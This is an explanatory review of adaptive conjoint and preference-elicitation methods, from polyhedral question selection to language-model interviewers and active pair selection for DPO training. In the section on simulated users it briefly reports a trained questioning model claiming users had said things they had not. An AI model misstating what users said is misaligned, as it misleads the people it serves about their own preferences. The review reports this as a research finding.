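In the screening stage, the probability that the respondent marks reply x as a possibility is σ(u(x) − t), where t is her threshold, which the model estimates along with the partworths. For the tournament, the Bradley-Terry formula has three strengths in its denominator instead of two. The product of the probabilities of all her answers measures how well any set of partworths fits the whole interview.

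Respondents make fewer errors when building an option than when comparing complete ones, but the standard analysis assumes the same amount of noise at every stage. Sawtooth Software offers a model with a separate noise level for each stage, but it needs about 300 respondents to estimate those levels reliably, and the standard analysis performs nearly as well.

### Borrowing from other respondents

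Even a long interview leaves some of a person's partworths uncertain. Analysts usually reduce this uncertainty with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates everyone's partworths together. It assumes that each respondent's partworths come from a distribution for the whole group, usually a bell curve whose mean and spread are unknown. The computer draws plausible partworths for each respondent, given her answers and the current group distribution, and then draws a new mean and spread for the group, given everyone's partworths. After thousands of rounds, the draws approximate the posterior for the group's mean and spread and for each person's partworths.

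A simplified calculation for one partworth shows the effect. If her own answers suggest the value b and the group's mean is m, the combined estimate is

m + (b − m) · V/(V + s²),

where V is the variance between people and s² is the error variance of b. Suppose the group's average value for a warning is 1 and her own answers suggest 3. If V is 0.5 and s² is 1.5, the estimate is 1.5, much closer to the group's average than to her own answers. With more answers, s² might fall to 0.5, and the estimate would rise to 2. If people differed very little, with a V of 0.1, it would be only 1.13 after the shorter interview.

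The group distribution resembles the prior that an adaptive program starts from, but the analyst estimates it from the same survey, usually after the last interview, when it can no longer affect anyone's questions. Hierarchical Bayes generally improves predictions, but it makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are, especially those who have answered few questions. To estimate how many people hold a minority view about AI behaviour, an analyst should therefore not just count the individual estimates on that side.

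### A rule is not a large partworth

Suppose the respondent's rule is that an assistant must never deceive her, and we give her partworths of 2 for directness, 1 for a warning and −4 for the false claim about a doctor. A direct reply with a warning and the false claim has a utility of −1, and an honest, general reply without a warning has a utility of 0. The logit model predicts that she would choose the dishonest reply 27% of the time, but under her rule she would never choose it.

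A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. She rejected every reply with the false claim, so the model fits her answers better the more negative the claim's partworth becomes, and only the group distribution keeps the estimate finite. Johnson and Orme explain that hierarchical Bayes pulls the partworth of an "unacceptable" feature toward the group's value, so it stays strongly negative but other features can still outweigh it.

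For laptops this may well be right, since a person who calls a small hard drive unacceptable might still buy one at half price. But a person who objects to being deceived might not accept deception in exchange for any other benefit. Researchers can keep such a rule as a separate result, because the software counts how many respondents declared each feature unacceptable. A developer could then exclude the AI replies that break the rule and use the partworths only to choose among the rest.

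"Never deceive" also covers much more than this interview tested. She confirmed a rule about false claims that a doctor had checked a reply. Her answers don't show whether she would accept an assistant that helped her friends hide a surprise party from her.

### Cutting away impossible partworths

The mathematical methods use only ordinary choice questions. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed using geometry to select the options. Each possible set of partworths is a point in a space with one dimension per partworth. If respondents always choose the option with the highest utility, each answer rules out the points that would have led to a different choice. The remaining points form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

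Two partworths can both be measured in seconds, as the extra reading time the respondent would accept to get each feature. If directness is worth between 0 and 60 seconds to her and a warning between 0 and 20, the possible values fill a rectangle 60 wide and 20 high on a graph with directness along the bottom and the warning up the side. The program offers her a direct reply and a general one that takes 30 seconds less to read, both without a warning. If she picks the direct reply, directness must be worth more than 30 seconds to her. On the graph, a vertical line at 30 seconds divides the rectangle in half, and her answer rules out the left half.

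Asking whether a warning is worth 10 seconds would also have halved the rectangle, but with a horizontal line. The remaining strip would be 60 wide and 10 high, with the value of directness as uncertain as before. Asking whether directness is worth 55 seconds would probably have removed only a thin slice. If all points are equally likely, that question leaves an average area of 1,017 out of 1,200, compared with 600 for a cut through the middle. A good question therefore cuts the region near its centre and across its longest axis.

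With a dozen partworths, finding the longest line inside the polyhedron would take too long, so the program finds a central point, well away from all the sides, and fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. It then extends the ellipsoid's longest axis in both directions until it meets the sides of the polyhedron. The two end points are sets of partworths that the respondent could have, and they are about as different as her answers so far allow.

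The program then finds the option that a person with each set of partworths would choose, considering only options whose total worth to a respondent at the centre is within a set limit. These two options become the next question. Both come close to the limit, so a respondent at the centre would find them almost equally attractive. If the two options are the same, the program tries another limit. For questions with four options, it uses the two longest axes.

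### When one answer is wrong

This works badly if people make mistakes. Suppose directness is worth 40 seconds to the respondent, but she misreads the first question and picks the shorter, general reply. The program removes every value above 30. Later questions might ask whether directness is worth 15 seconds and then 22.5, and she would correctly answer yes each time. The estimate would rise toward 30 but never reach 40. If she makes a mistake on one answer in ten on average, she has a 28% chance of answering 12 questions without excluding her own partworths.

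*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) fixes this by assuming that respondents choose the highest-utility option only with a certain probability. If that probability is 90%, the mistaken answer leaves a 10% chance that directness is worth more than 30 seconds, and later answers can raise that chance again. The posterior becomes a weighted mixture of polyhedra. After the first answer, the half of the rectangle that agrees with it has a weight of 0.8 and the whole rectangle 0.2.

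The number of polyhedra can double with each answer, reaching 65,536 after sixteen, because any subset of the answers might be the reliable ones. The program therefore starts with the polyhedra that have the largest weights and stops after one second. The method also assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every question, although they presumably make more mistakes when the options are close. In simulations with a more realistic pattern of errors, the exact error rate assumed mattered little unless the researchers set it close to zero or to the rate expected from random choice.

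Sauré and Vielma's *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* avoids the growing collection of polyhedra by representing the posterior as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, whose most probable values form an ellipsoid. It uses the logit model, so an answer shifts and narrows the distribution but never rules any partworths out. The exact posterior after an answer isn't quite normal, so the program replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariances. Calculating these requires integrating over only one variable, however many partworths there are, because a choice between two options depends only on the difference in their utilities.

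They also worked out how to weigh the two rules for a good cut against each other. One version of their score is equivalent to the D-optimal score, which rewards an even predicted split and a large variance in the difference in utility. An even split means that the cut passes near the centre of the ellipsoid, and a large variance means that it runs across the longest axis. A question with an even split and a variance of 2 scores log 1.50, but one with a split of 73 to 27 and a variance of 3 scores log 1.59. In such cases, the program should choose the less even split to learn about the most uncertain partworths.

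### Tests with simulated respondents

In 2007, Toubia and colleagues compared the polyhedral methods with several alternatives, using ten sets of 100 simulated respondents for each condition. Each respondent answered eight questions with four options. The table gives the error in the hierarchical Bayes estimates of the partworths, as a fraction of the partworths' average size. The "tuned" questionnaire is a fixed one that the researchers optimised for the average respondent.

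| Simulated respondents | Random | Fixed | Fixed, tuned | Polyhedral | Probabilistic | Probabilistic with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, diverse | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.487 | 0.448 |
| Consistent, similar | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Noisy, diverse | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.584 |
| Noisy, similar | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.595 |

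Adaptation helped most when respondents differed from one another and answered consistently. When they were similar and answered inconsistently, a fixed questionnaire did about as well as the best adaptive method. For consistent respondents, allowing for mistakes reduced the error only slightly, and most of the further improvement came from a prior describing the population. That prior roughly matched the distribution from which the researchers had drawn the partworths, and a real study would rarely have one so accurate. The tuned questionnaire had a similar advantage because it used the population's true average.

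The 2004 simulations, in which respondents answered 16 questions, are a further reason for caution. For consistent and diverse respondents, Toubia and colleagues found an error of 0.570 with polyhedral questions, 0.595 with random questions and 0.815 with a fixed questionnaire. Comparing the polyhedral questions only with the fixed questionnaire would therefore lead a reader to greatly overestimate how much the geometry contributed.

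Sauré and Vielma tested the ellipsoidal method on 100 simulated respondents per condition, with 12 features and two options per question. After 16 questions, it predicted 82% of new choices by noisy and diverse respondents, compared with 74% for the original polyhedral method and 76% for the probabilistic one. When they used the same individual Bayesian estimation for all three, the older methods improved to 76% and 77%, so most of the ellipsoidal method's advantage came from better questions. Selecting each question took less than a third of a second on average.

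The simulation favoured the ellipsoidal method, because respondents answered exactly as its model assumes and their partworths came from its prior. Sauré and Vielma therefore repeated the test with a prior centred on the wrong values. With hierarchical Bayes, the ellipsoidal method still predicted best after 16 questions, at 88% against 86% for both older methods, but after four questions the probabilistic method predicted better, at 83% against 79%. They did not include random questions in the comparison or test the method on real people.

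### Tests with students and wine drinkers

The first real use of the polyhedral method was a survey of 354 potential students for a business school that was redesigning its executive courses. They chose among four courses in each of 12 questions, and 95% of those who started these questions finished them. The survey showed that the program could select balanced questions for real people without tiring them out. Everyone received questions selected by the polyhedral method, so the survey couldn't test whether other questions would have worked better.

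The 2007 paper made that comparison with 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each answered two sets of questions about wines that differed in type, origin, winery, price and closure, such as a cork or a screw cap. A different method selected the first ten questions in each set. Later, participants ranked six cases of wine, knowing that one in 200 would win a case and get their first choice if it was available. Australians ranked them hypothetically, for legal reasons. The researchers then checked how well the partworths from each set predicted the ranking.

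Among 527 Australians and New Zealanders, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.468 with the original polyhedral questions and 0.430 with a fixed questionnaire. A second study, with 1,728 other participants, compared the probabilistic method with a tuned fixed questionnaire. In Australia and New Zealand, the correlations were 0.483 with the probabilistic method and 0.449 with the fixed questionnaire. In the United States they were 0.300 and 0.293, and the fixed questionnaire did slightly better in one of the two American panels. Neither study's overall difference quite reached significance at the 5% level. Because of a programming error, 204 Australians answered both kinds of polyhedral questions, and the probabilistic kind did better, but not significantly. Overall, there is only weak evidence from real people that the probabilistic method improves on the original.

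The method of estimating partworths mattered at least as much as the method of selecting questions. Averaged over all the question-selection methods, hierarchical Bayes reached a correlation of 0.411, compared with 0.350 to 0.366 for estimates taken directly from the polyhedra.

The choice of questions could still change the conclusions. American participants' answers to the tuned fixed questions implied that screw-capped wine would win 44.3% of the market at a $10 discount, while their answers to the probabilistic polyhedral questions implied 39.8%, a significant difference. If the results from two sets of questions about AI replies differed by that much, a developer's decision on a close policy question could depend on which set it used.

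### How well the commercial interview predicts choices

In *Comparing results of CBC and ACBC with real product selection*, Chapman and Alford (2014) checked the commercial interview against market data. Every respondent completed both the interview and a standard choice-based questionnaire about the same line of computer accessories. For a choice between two products, the interview's prediction agreed closely with the market. For a set of four, its error was 15–25% lower than the standard questionnaire's. The interview also gave higher estimates of customers' price sensitivity than the questionnaire did.

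Market data are a much harder test than further survey questions, and having the same people answer both questionnaires removes differences between samples. But the study covered only one product line, and comparing shares among four products could easily have given a different result for another line. Sawtooth Software also published the study in its own research series.

A broader review, *Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Cunningham, Deal and Chen, 2010), reached similar conclusions. It examined randomised trials and studies in which the same people tried both methods, to consider using the adaptive interview for health services. The adaptive interview took longer than conventional conjoint surveys, but people found it more engaging. In most of the studies, it also estimated partworths more precisely and better predicted both further survey choices and real product decisions.

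These comparisons test the interview as a whole, so they can't show that adapting the questions caused the improvement. In Johnson and Orme's laptop study, the interview took a median of 11.6 minutes and the standard questionnaire 5.4. Extra answers, a change of format every few minutes or the chance to state firm rules could each explain the better predictions. Sawtooth Software argues that length alone is an unlikely explanation, because predictions from standard questionnaires improve little after 10 to 15 choices. But in the one study where the company made the standard questionnaire take longer than the adaptive interview, the two predicted equally well. That study isn't conclusive, because it had only four attributes, fewer than the company recommends for the interview. The wine study found only a small benefit from question selection, and it isolates that effect much better because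 both sets had ten selected questions of the same kind.

The choice of test also matters. Johnson and Orme point out that someone who hurries through a questionnaire by always picking the same brand can answer the test questions the same way. The questionnaire then predicts the test answers well without revealing what else the person values. A harder test has respondents choose among several of their own earlier favourites, which probably share the brand. A researcher studying AI replies could test predictions on replies that all have the feature a respondent insists on.

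Giving respondents a reason to answer carefully can improve predictions as much as adapting the questions. A researcher can promise respondents a product that matches their choices, so that careless answers may get them one they don't want. In four experiments with products ranging from pizza menus to fitness trackers, an adaptive interview without this incentive predicted real choices about as well as a standard questionnaire with it. Combining the two gave the best predictions but took the longest. The incentive made people deliberate more, and the adaptive interview made the survey more enjoyable. A study of AI behaviour could offer a comparable incentive by giving respondents an assistant that behaves as their answers imply they want.

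## Adaptive questioning with language models

In the conjoint interviews, a researcher lists the attributes, sets their levels and writes the options before the interviews begin. This works for laptops and wine, but replies from an AI can differ in far more ways than anyone would think to list. A language model can propose the attributes, write the questions, and turn free-text answers into evidence about what the respondent values.

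In some systems, the language model chooses the next question using only its instructions and the conversation so far. In others, a statistical rule such as expected information gain chooses the question, and the model only puts it into words. A system with a statistical rule keeps an explicit posterior, so a researcher can check the system's estimate of the respondent's preferences and how certain that estimate is.

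### The model as interviewer

GATE (generative active task elicitation) is the best-known early system in which the language model alone chooses the questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a topic description and the conversation so far, and told it to write an informative question that was easy to answer. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented borderline cases for the respondent to judge. After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate how likely the respondent was to say yes to each new case.

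There were 388 respondents, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. Some answered questions about which online articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every topic, although the sample for the moral question was too small to rule out chance.

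The paragraphs sometimes failed because participants had not thought through their own rules. One wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

For the article topic, Li and colleagues also tried showing people real news articles, chosen either at random or evenly from 15 clusters of similar articles. GPT-4's open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than either method. But neither method used a respondent's answers to choose the next article, and an open answer can reveal much more than a yes or no about one headline. The advantage may have come from the free text rather than from adapting the questions. Including a fixed list of open-ended questions would have separated the effect of free text from the effect of adapting.

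Developers can also train a model to ask questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with written profiles of film viewers and deleted the facts one by one, from the most specific to the most general. For each deleted fact, a language model wrote a question that would recover it. A smaller model then learned to ask these questions in reverse order, so that it would ask about genres before directors. Training helped the model reconstruct the profiles, but simulated viewers answered its questions. The designers also ordered the questions by what they considered natural, without measuring how much each answer would reveal.

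Models newer than GPT-4 have struggled with this task too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* cites a large evaluation of frontier models in which 29% of attempts to ask about preferences led to replies that suited the user less than a generic one.

### A rule that chooses and a model that words the question

OPEN was an early system that used a language model to propose features and a Bayesian rule to choose comparisons. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and had it rank them by importance. They used the ranking to shape the prior, giving higher-ranked features a larger variance in people's partworths.

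Each option in a question combined two of the ten features, which gave 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. The program picked the pair with the largest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turned the pair into an ordinary question, with an invented article to illustrate each option. After each answer, the program updated its posterior with the Bradley-Terry model.

Between 39 and 48 people tested each version. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. The Bayesian model predicted these choices better when the rule had selected the pairs to ask about than when GPT-4 had. It also predicted better than GPT-4 from the same answers. The wording affected the predictions too, which were much worse for people who saw the bare lists of features and had to interpret them unaided.

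Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4's open-ended questions were far more informative than either kind of pair when GPT-4 made the predictions. Their Bayesian model made even better predictions from pairs, but it couldn't use free-text answers, so they had to choose between that model and open-ended questions.

The experiment didn't include random pairs, so the rule may have done better than GPT-4 because it chose pairs well or because GPT-4 chose them badly. Some participants' comments suggest that GPT-4 chose badly. One person who had answered GPT-4's pairs complained that it never compared their earlier choices with each other, which a program must do to learn how strongly someone prefers one topic to another.

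A rule can also choose among questions that language models have already written. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), two models each wrote a question for the same point in a conversation. A person who did not know which model wrote which question picked the one that would better narrow down the remaining possibilities, and in 153 of 200 cases this was the question with the higher expected information gain. Information gain therefore agrees fairly well with human judgement about which question narrows down the possibilities, but a question that does so can still be confusing or intrusive.

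### Learning the features from other people's choices

GPT-4 drew OPEN's features from its general knowledge. Reward factorization learns them from choices that earlier raters have made. A reward function gives each reply a number that stands for its utility to the user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write it as

u(x) = λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x).

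Each φ is a base reward that scores the reply on one learned dimension, and each λ is the weight this user gives that dimension. The toothache example has the same form, with φ₁ for directness and φ₂ for the warning, but here a neural network learns the dimensions. It starts from a table of choices, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of replies, and finds a few dimensions that account for most of the choices. GPT-4 later gave these dimensions labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

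This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets include. Each participant in PRISM had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters and filled in the table with the models' choices.

For a new user, the program only has to estimate the weights. It looks for the pair whose difference in utility has the largest variance, xᵀΣx in the notation of the D-optimal score. It then has a language model write two replies that lie in opposite directions along the most uncertain dimension or mix of dimensions. Unlike the D-optimal score, this rule ignores how predictable the answer is. It would rank a pair with a variance of 3 and a predicted split of 98 to 2 above an evenly split pair with a variance of 2, although the answer to the second would reveal much more.

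With simulated users, the rule still did much better than random selection. The program predicted preferences as well from 15 pairs chosen by the rule as from more than 40 chosen at random. But these users were easy to learn about. In one of the two datasets, each had just two traits, such as a taste for concise replies, from a list of 14.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each judged 15 pairs. In 15 further pairs, the volunteers preferred a reply tailored to them over GPT-4o's default reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This part of the study did not compare selected pairs with random ones. It also can't show how well the replies suited each individual, because a change that nearly everyone likes would beat the default too. Showing volunteers some replies tailored to another volunteer's weights would have tested how much the individual tailoring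 mattered.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* suggests that the choice of question may matter less than the choice of model. Its method, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples. It then asks a new user about up to five of 15 criteria for a good reply, choosing each by information gain, and predicts the rest. The resulting replies met 80.8% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by trial and error to ask questions. CAPE's statistical model had about 12,000 parameters.

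Most of CAPE's advantage came from information about which preferences go together. Adaptive selection saved only about one further question per conversation. When preferences are closely linked, an answer about almost any of them helps predict the others, so choosing questions adaptively helps less. When two users answered a question differently, the language model changed its next question at most 28% of the time, compared with 39% to 62% for CAPE.

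The study also shows how simulated users can mislead. When the researchers made them more talkative, the trained language model started to claim that users had said things they hadn't. The simulated users accepted this, though real people would probably have objected. In the GATE study, GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and email addresses, but not their answers about whether stealing bread is wrong. Questions about how an AI should behave are often more like the question about stealing bread.

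### Different kinds of question on one scale

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN by letting the program choose between several kinds of question. In its example, an investor chooses among 75 portfolios. The program can ask her to pick one of two portfolios, say which of two considerations matters more, or confirm a firm rule such as a limit on risk. She can also describe what she wants in her own words. A language model then rates how strongly her statement supports each consideration, and the program uses these ratings to update the same posterior.

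The program compares questions by calculating how much each should reduce the entropy of the ranking of portfolios. It treats sets of partworths that rank the portfolios identically as the same, because it only needs to recommend one portfolio. The language model puts the chosen question into words. It also proposes new considerations during the conversation, which the program accepts only if it can link them to measured features of the portfolios.

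To compare different kinds of question on one scale, the program has to assume how reliably people answer each kind. In the toothache example, a choice between a direct reply and a general one with a warning is worth 0.16 bits. The program could instead ask the respondent which feature matters more to her. If 90% of people answer that correctly, the question is worth 0.53 bits and the program should ask it. If only 60% do, it is worth 0.03 bits. The 60% figure may be closer to the truth, since in the OPEN study people's rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly.

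GUIDE partly corrects for bad assumptions by lowering the score of any kind of question whose recent answers have not reduced the entropy. But entropy measures how uncertain the program is, so this correction can't detect answers that make the program more certain of something false.

In the test, Claude Sonnet 5 played five investors, such as a cautious retiree, in place of human participants. There were 50 runs of 15 questions each. The table shows average regret, which is how much less utility the recommended portfolio had than the best one.

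| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, pairs only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, pairs and population prior | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, pairs, population prior and new considerations | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, full system | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the good start partly to the population prior, which they built from a survey of investors. But adding the prior alone made no difference. Regret fell sharply only when the program could also find new considerations during the conversation. The prior may still help once the program can do this, because no version found new considerations without also using the prior.

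Using several kinds of question helped slightly at first and then hurt. The full system's regret doubled between the fifth question and the fifteenth, while regret kept falling in the version that used only pairs. According to Tiwari and colleagues, a late question of a rarely used kind can look informative but worsen an estimate that was already good. They expect the system's stopping rule to end most conversations before this happens, but they switched it off for the test.

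The comparison with OPEN favours GUIDE. The investors' hidden utilities were weighted sums of the portfolio features that GUIDE works with, while OPEN used ten yes-or-no features proposed by GPT-5.4 mini. GUIDE also used a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the versions in the table chose questions at random, so the results don't show how much the information score contributed.

### Picking survey questions and stopping early

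*VISTA* selects from questions that survey researchers have already written. It represents a respondent's values as 32 numbers and keeps a posterior over them. It then asks the question whose answer should best predict the respondent's answers to a set of target questions, and stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's. It uses a language model only at the end, adjusting the model's internal activations so that it answers as the respondent would.

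The researchers tested this on real people's answers to the World Values Survey. For each of 848 respondents in the United States and Britain, the program chose questions and looked up the recorded answers. They measured success as a share of the improvement in prediction that a respondent's full set of answers would have brought. One question gave 44% of that improvement and two gave 70%. The program stopped after eight questions on average, when it had reached 94%. A standard adaptive test stopped after about seven questions with 31%, but it assumes that a single trait explains all the answers, which is implausible for a survey that covers both religion and economics.

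The advantage was much smaller for a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, where the program achieved 62% of the possible improvement and the standard test 58%. This difference could be due to chance.

Even a large share of the possible improvement in prediction can be small. In a separate test with full sets of answers to the World Values Survey, the language model correctly predicted 64.9% of a person's other answers when adjusted to that person, and 63.3% when adjusted to the average respondent. On questions that divided the population, the figures were 55.5% and 51.9%.

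The main comparisons were between whole systems, each with its own way of predicting answers, so better question selection explains only part of the differences. The test also used answers that respondents had given years earlier, when they took the survey in its usual form. It therefore shows which recorded answers are most useful, but not how people would have answered if a program had asked them eight of the questions in a different order.

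### Features that nobody proposed

If the list of features lacks something a respondent cares about, the program will fail to learn that preference and may attribute her choices to another feature. Suppose the respondent with the toothache question cares only about whether the reply asks what other medicines she takes, and values that at 2. The program's list includes only directness and warnings. A language model writes the replies, and 80% of its general replies happen to ask about other medicines, compared with 20% of its direct ones.

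She will choose a general reply over a direct one 73% of the time, as would a respondent with a partworth of −1 for directness. As she answers more questions, the program assigns a higher probability to her disliking direct replies. The assistant might then give her a vague answer that doesn't ask about her medicines and is useless to her.

Handa and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN's fixed list of features is a limitation. Learning the features from data doesn't remove the problem, because a base reward can only capture differences that mattered to the earlier raters. The base rewards for the 28 volunteers came from simulated users who differed on seven attributes, such as length. If a volunteer cared mostly about something that none of the seven covered, no choice of pairs could have revealed it.

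GUIDE's open answers offer a partial solution, since a respondent can raise a concern that nobody anticipated. But the program rejects any concern it can't link to a measured feature. Portfolios come with figures for fees and volatility, whereas someone would first have to measure each new feature of AI replies, for instance by having a language model judge whether a reply asks about other medicines.

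### When the group stands in for the individual

Every system in this section asks fewer questions by assuming that a new respondent resembles other people. GUIDE's population prior makes this assumption explicit. In one example, investors over 55 tend to have a shorter time horizon than average, so the program would begin by assuming the same of a new investor of that age, which is wrong for the 20% of them whose horizon is longer than average. A developer can read and delete such a rule, but the assumptions of a language model interviewing alone are hidden. One participant who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions in the OPEN study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

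In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) used a simple model to show that an assistant that serves its users well on average may have no reason to ask questions. Suppose replies differ in ten yes-or-no features. A majority of 90% of users want one version and the other 10% want the opposite, but each person departs from their group on one feature in ten. If the assistant gives everyone the majority's version, it gets one feature wrong for a typical majority user and nine for a typical minority user, an average of 1.8 across all users.

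Asking about one feature would lower the average to 1.62. In the model, answering a question is as bad for the user as one wrong feature, so the assistant does better on average by not asking, and the minority keep getting almost the opposite of what they want.

Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to test how many questions a program should ask before guessing the rest of a person's tastes. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the best average result. When the researchers gave much more weight to the people whose tastes the program guessed worst, the best number was nine or ten. A stopping rule tuned to average accuracy will therefore tend to stop too early for people with unusual preferences.

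Even a fair number of answers may not be enough to predict a person's other opinions. *VISTA* tried this with 18 answers from each person in the American survey of opinions and beliefs. On questions where the person disagreed with the majority, using these answers raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, but only to 24%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because every question had two possible answers.

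## Choosing which comparisons to label for model training

An adaptive questionnaire asks questions to learn about the person answering. Developers who collect comparisons to train an AI instead want the labels that will improve the model most, and these may reveal almost nothing about the rater. For example, if a developer pairs a garbled reply to the toothache question with a clear one, nearly everyone will pick the clear one. That choice can teach a model to write clearly, even though it doesn't show whether the rater is frank or cautious.

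Comparisons can train a model in two ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the program that learns to predict raters' judgements is called a reward model. In the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer skips the reward model and adjusts the AI itself, making it more likely to write the preferred reply y⁺ and less likely to write the rejected reply y⁻. For each comparison, DPO minimises

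−log σ(m), where m = β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))].

Here π(y) is the probability that the AI writes reply y, π₀(y) is the same probability before training, and β is a constant that controls how close the AI stays to its starting point. The margin m measures how far training has already moved the AI toward the preferred reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has involved actively choosing comparisons from the start. The original method trained several reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which those models disagreed most (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the task as choosing each comparison, and sometimes each rater, to make the reward model as accurate as possible within a budget. But a more accurate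 reward model doesn't guarantee a better AI. Two studies from 2026 measured the trained AI directly and reached opposite conclusions.

### No better than random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the AI under training writes the replies to be compared. At each step, the AI wrote several replies to each prompt, a rule selected pairs of replies, and a judge labelled the pairs. The active rule first kept the prompts to which the AI's replies were least predictable. From these it took the pairs with the largest margin m, ignoring its sign. The paper compared this rule with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels.

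The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the prompts tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. All the judges were AI systems: three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was how often the judge that supplied the labels preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's.

Averaged over repeated runs, random selection gave a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and prompts, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. For example, with GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 55% of the time after training on random pairs and 49% of the time after training on actively selected pairs. GPT-5 therefore found no improvement from training on the actively selected pairs.

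Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random pairs. Computing time would matter less if human experts did the labelling, because their time is expensive, but the active rule would still have to reduce the number of labels needed, which it did not do here.

The win rates could also rise while a model got much worse. In one setup, a 2-billion-parameter model's win rate rose above 70% even though its average reply shrank from 206 characters to nothing within 500 steps. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

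Active selection sometimes prevented such a collapse. When a safety-focused reward model judged harmlessness, the 2-billion-parameter model lost 9.6 points of accuracy with random pairs and gained 0.1 with selected ones. The random runs varied so much that one very bad run out of three could account for the loss. The protection was also unreliable, since average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three of the 27 combinations with selected pairs, compared with six with random pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable but is hard to recommend as a default, given the resources it requires.

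### Pairs with a large gap in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got much better results from selection. Thirty models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks then estimated each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. A rule picked two of the replies, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The reply with the higher average became the preferred one. The ensemble learned from these labels before the next batch of 64 prompts.

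Suppose the ensemble predicts rewards of 2 and 1.5 for two good replies to the toothache question and −2 for a garbled one, each plus or minus 0.5. The probability that the best reply beats the second best could be from 38% to 82%, while the probability that it beats the garbled one is between 95% and 99%. The InfoMax rule picks the pair with the widest range, so it compares the two good replies. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper limit, so it compares the best reply with the garbled one. An adaptive questionnaire would reject that comparison because the answer is almost certain in advance.

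DRTS, the other new rule, also favors a large gap but chooses replies more randomly. It draws a reward for each reply from that reply's range of plausible rewards and picks the reply with the highest draw. It then draws again for each reply and picks the one with the lowest.

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the judge's average scores for the selected replies and the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100. The DPO column averages four benchmarks. The starting model scored 50.6 on that average and 29.0 on the reward-model benchmark.

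| Rule | Pair selected for each prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random replies and one of the other three | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
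| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two candidates for the best reply | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
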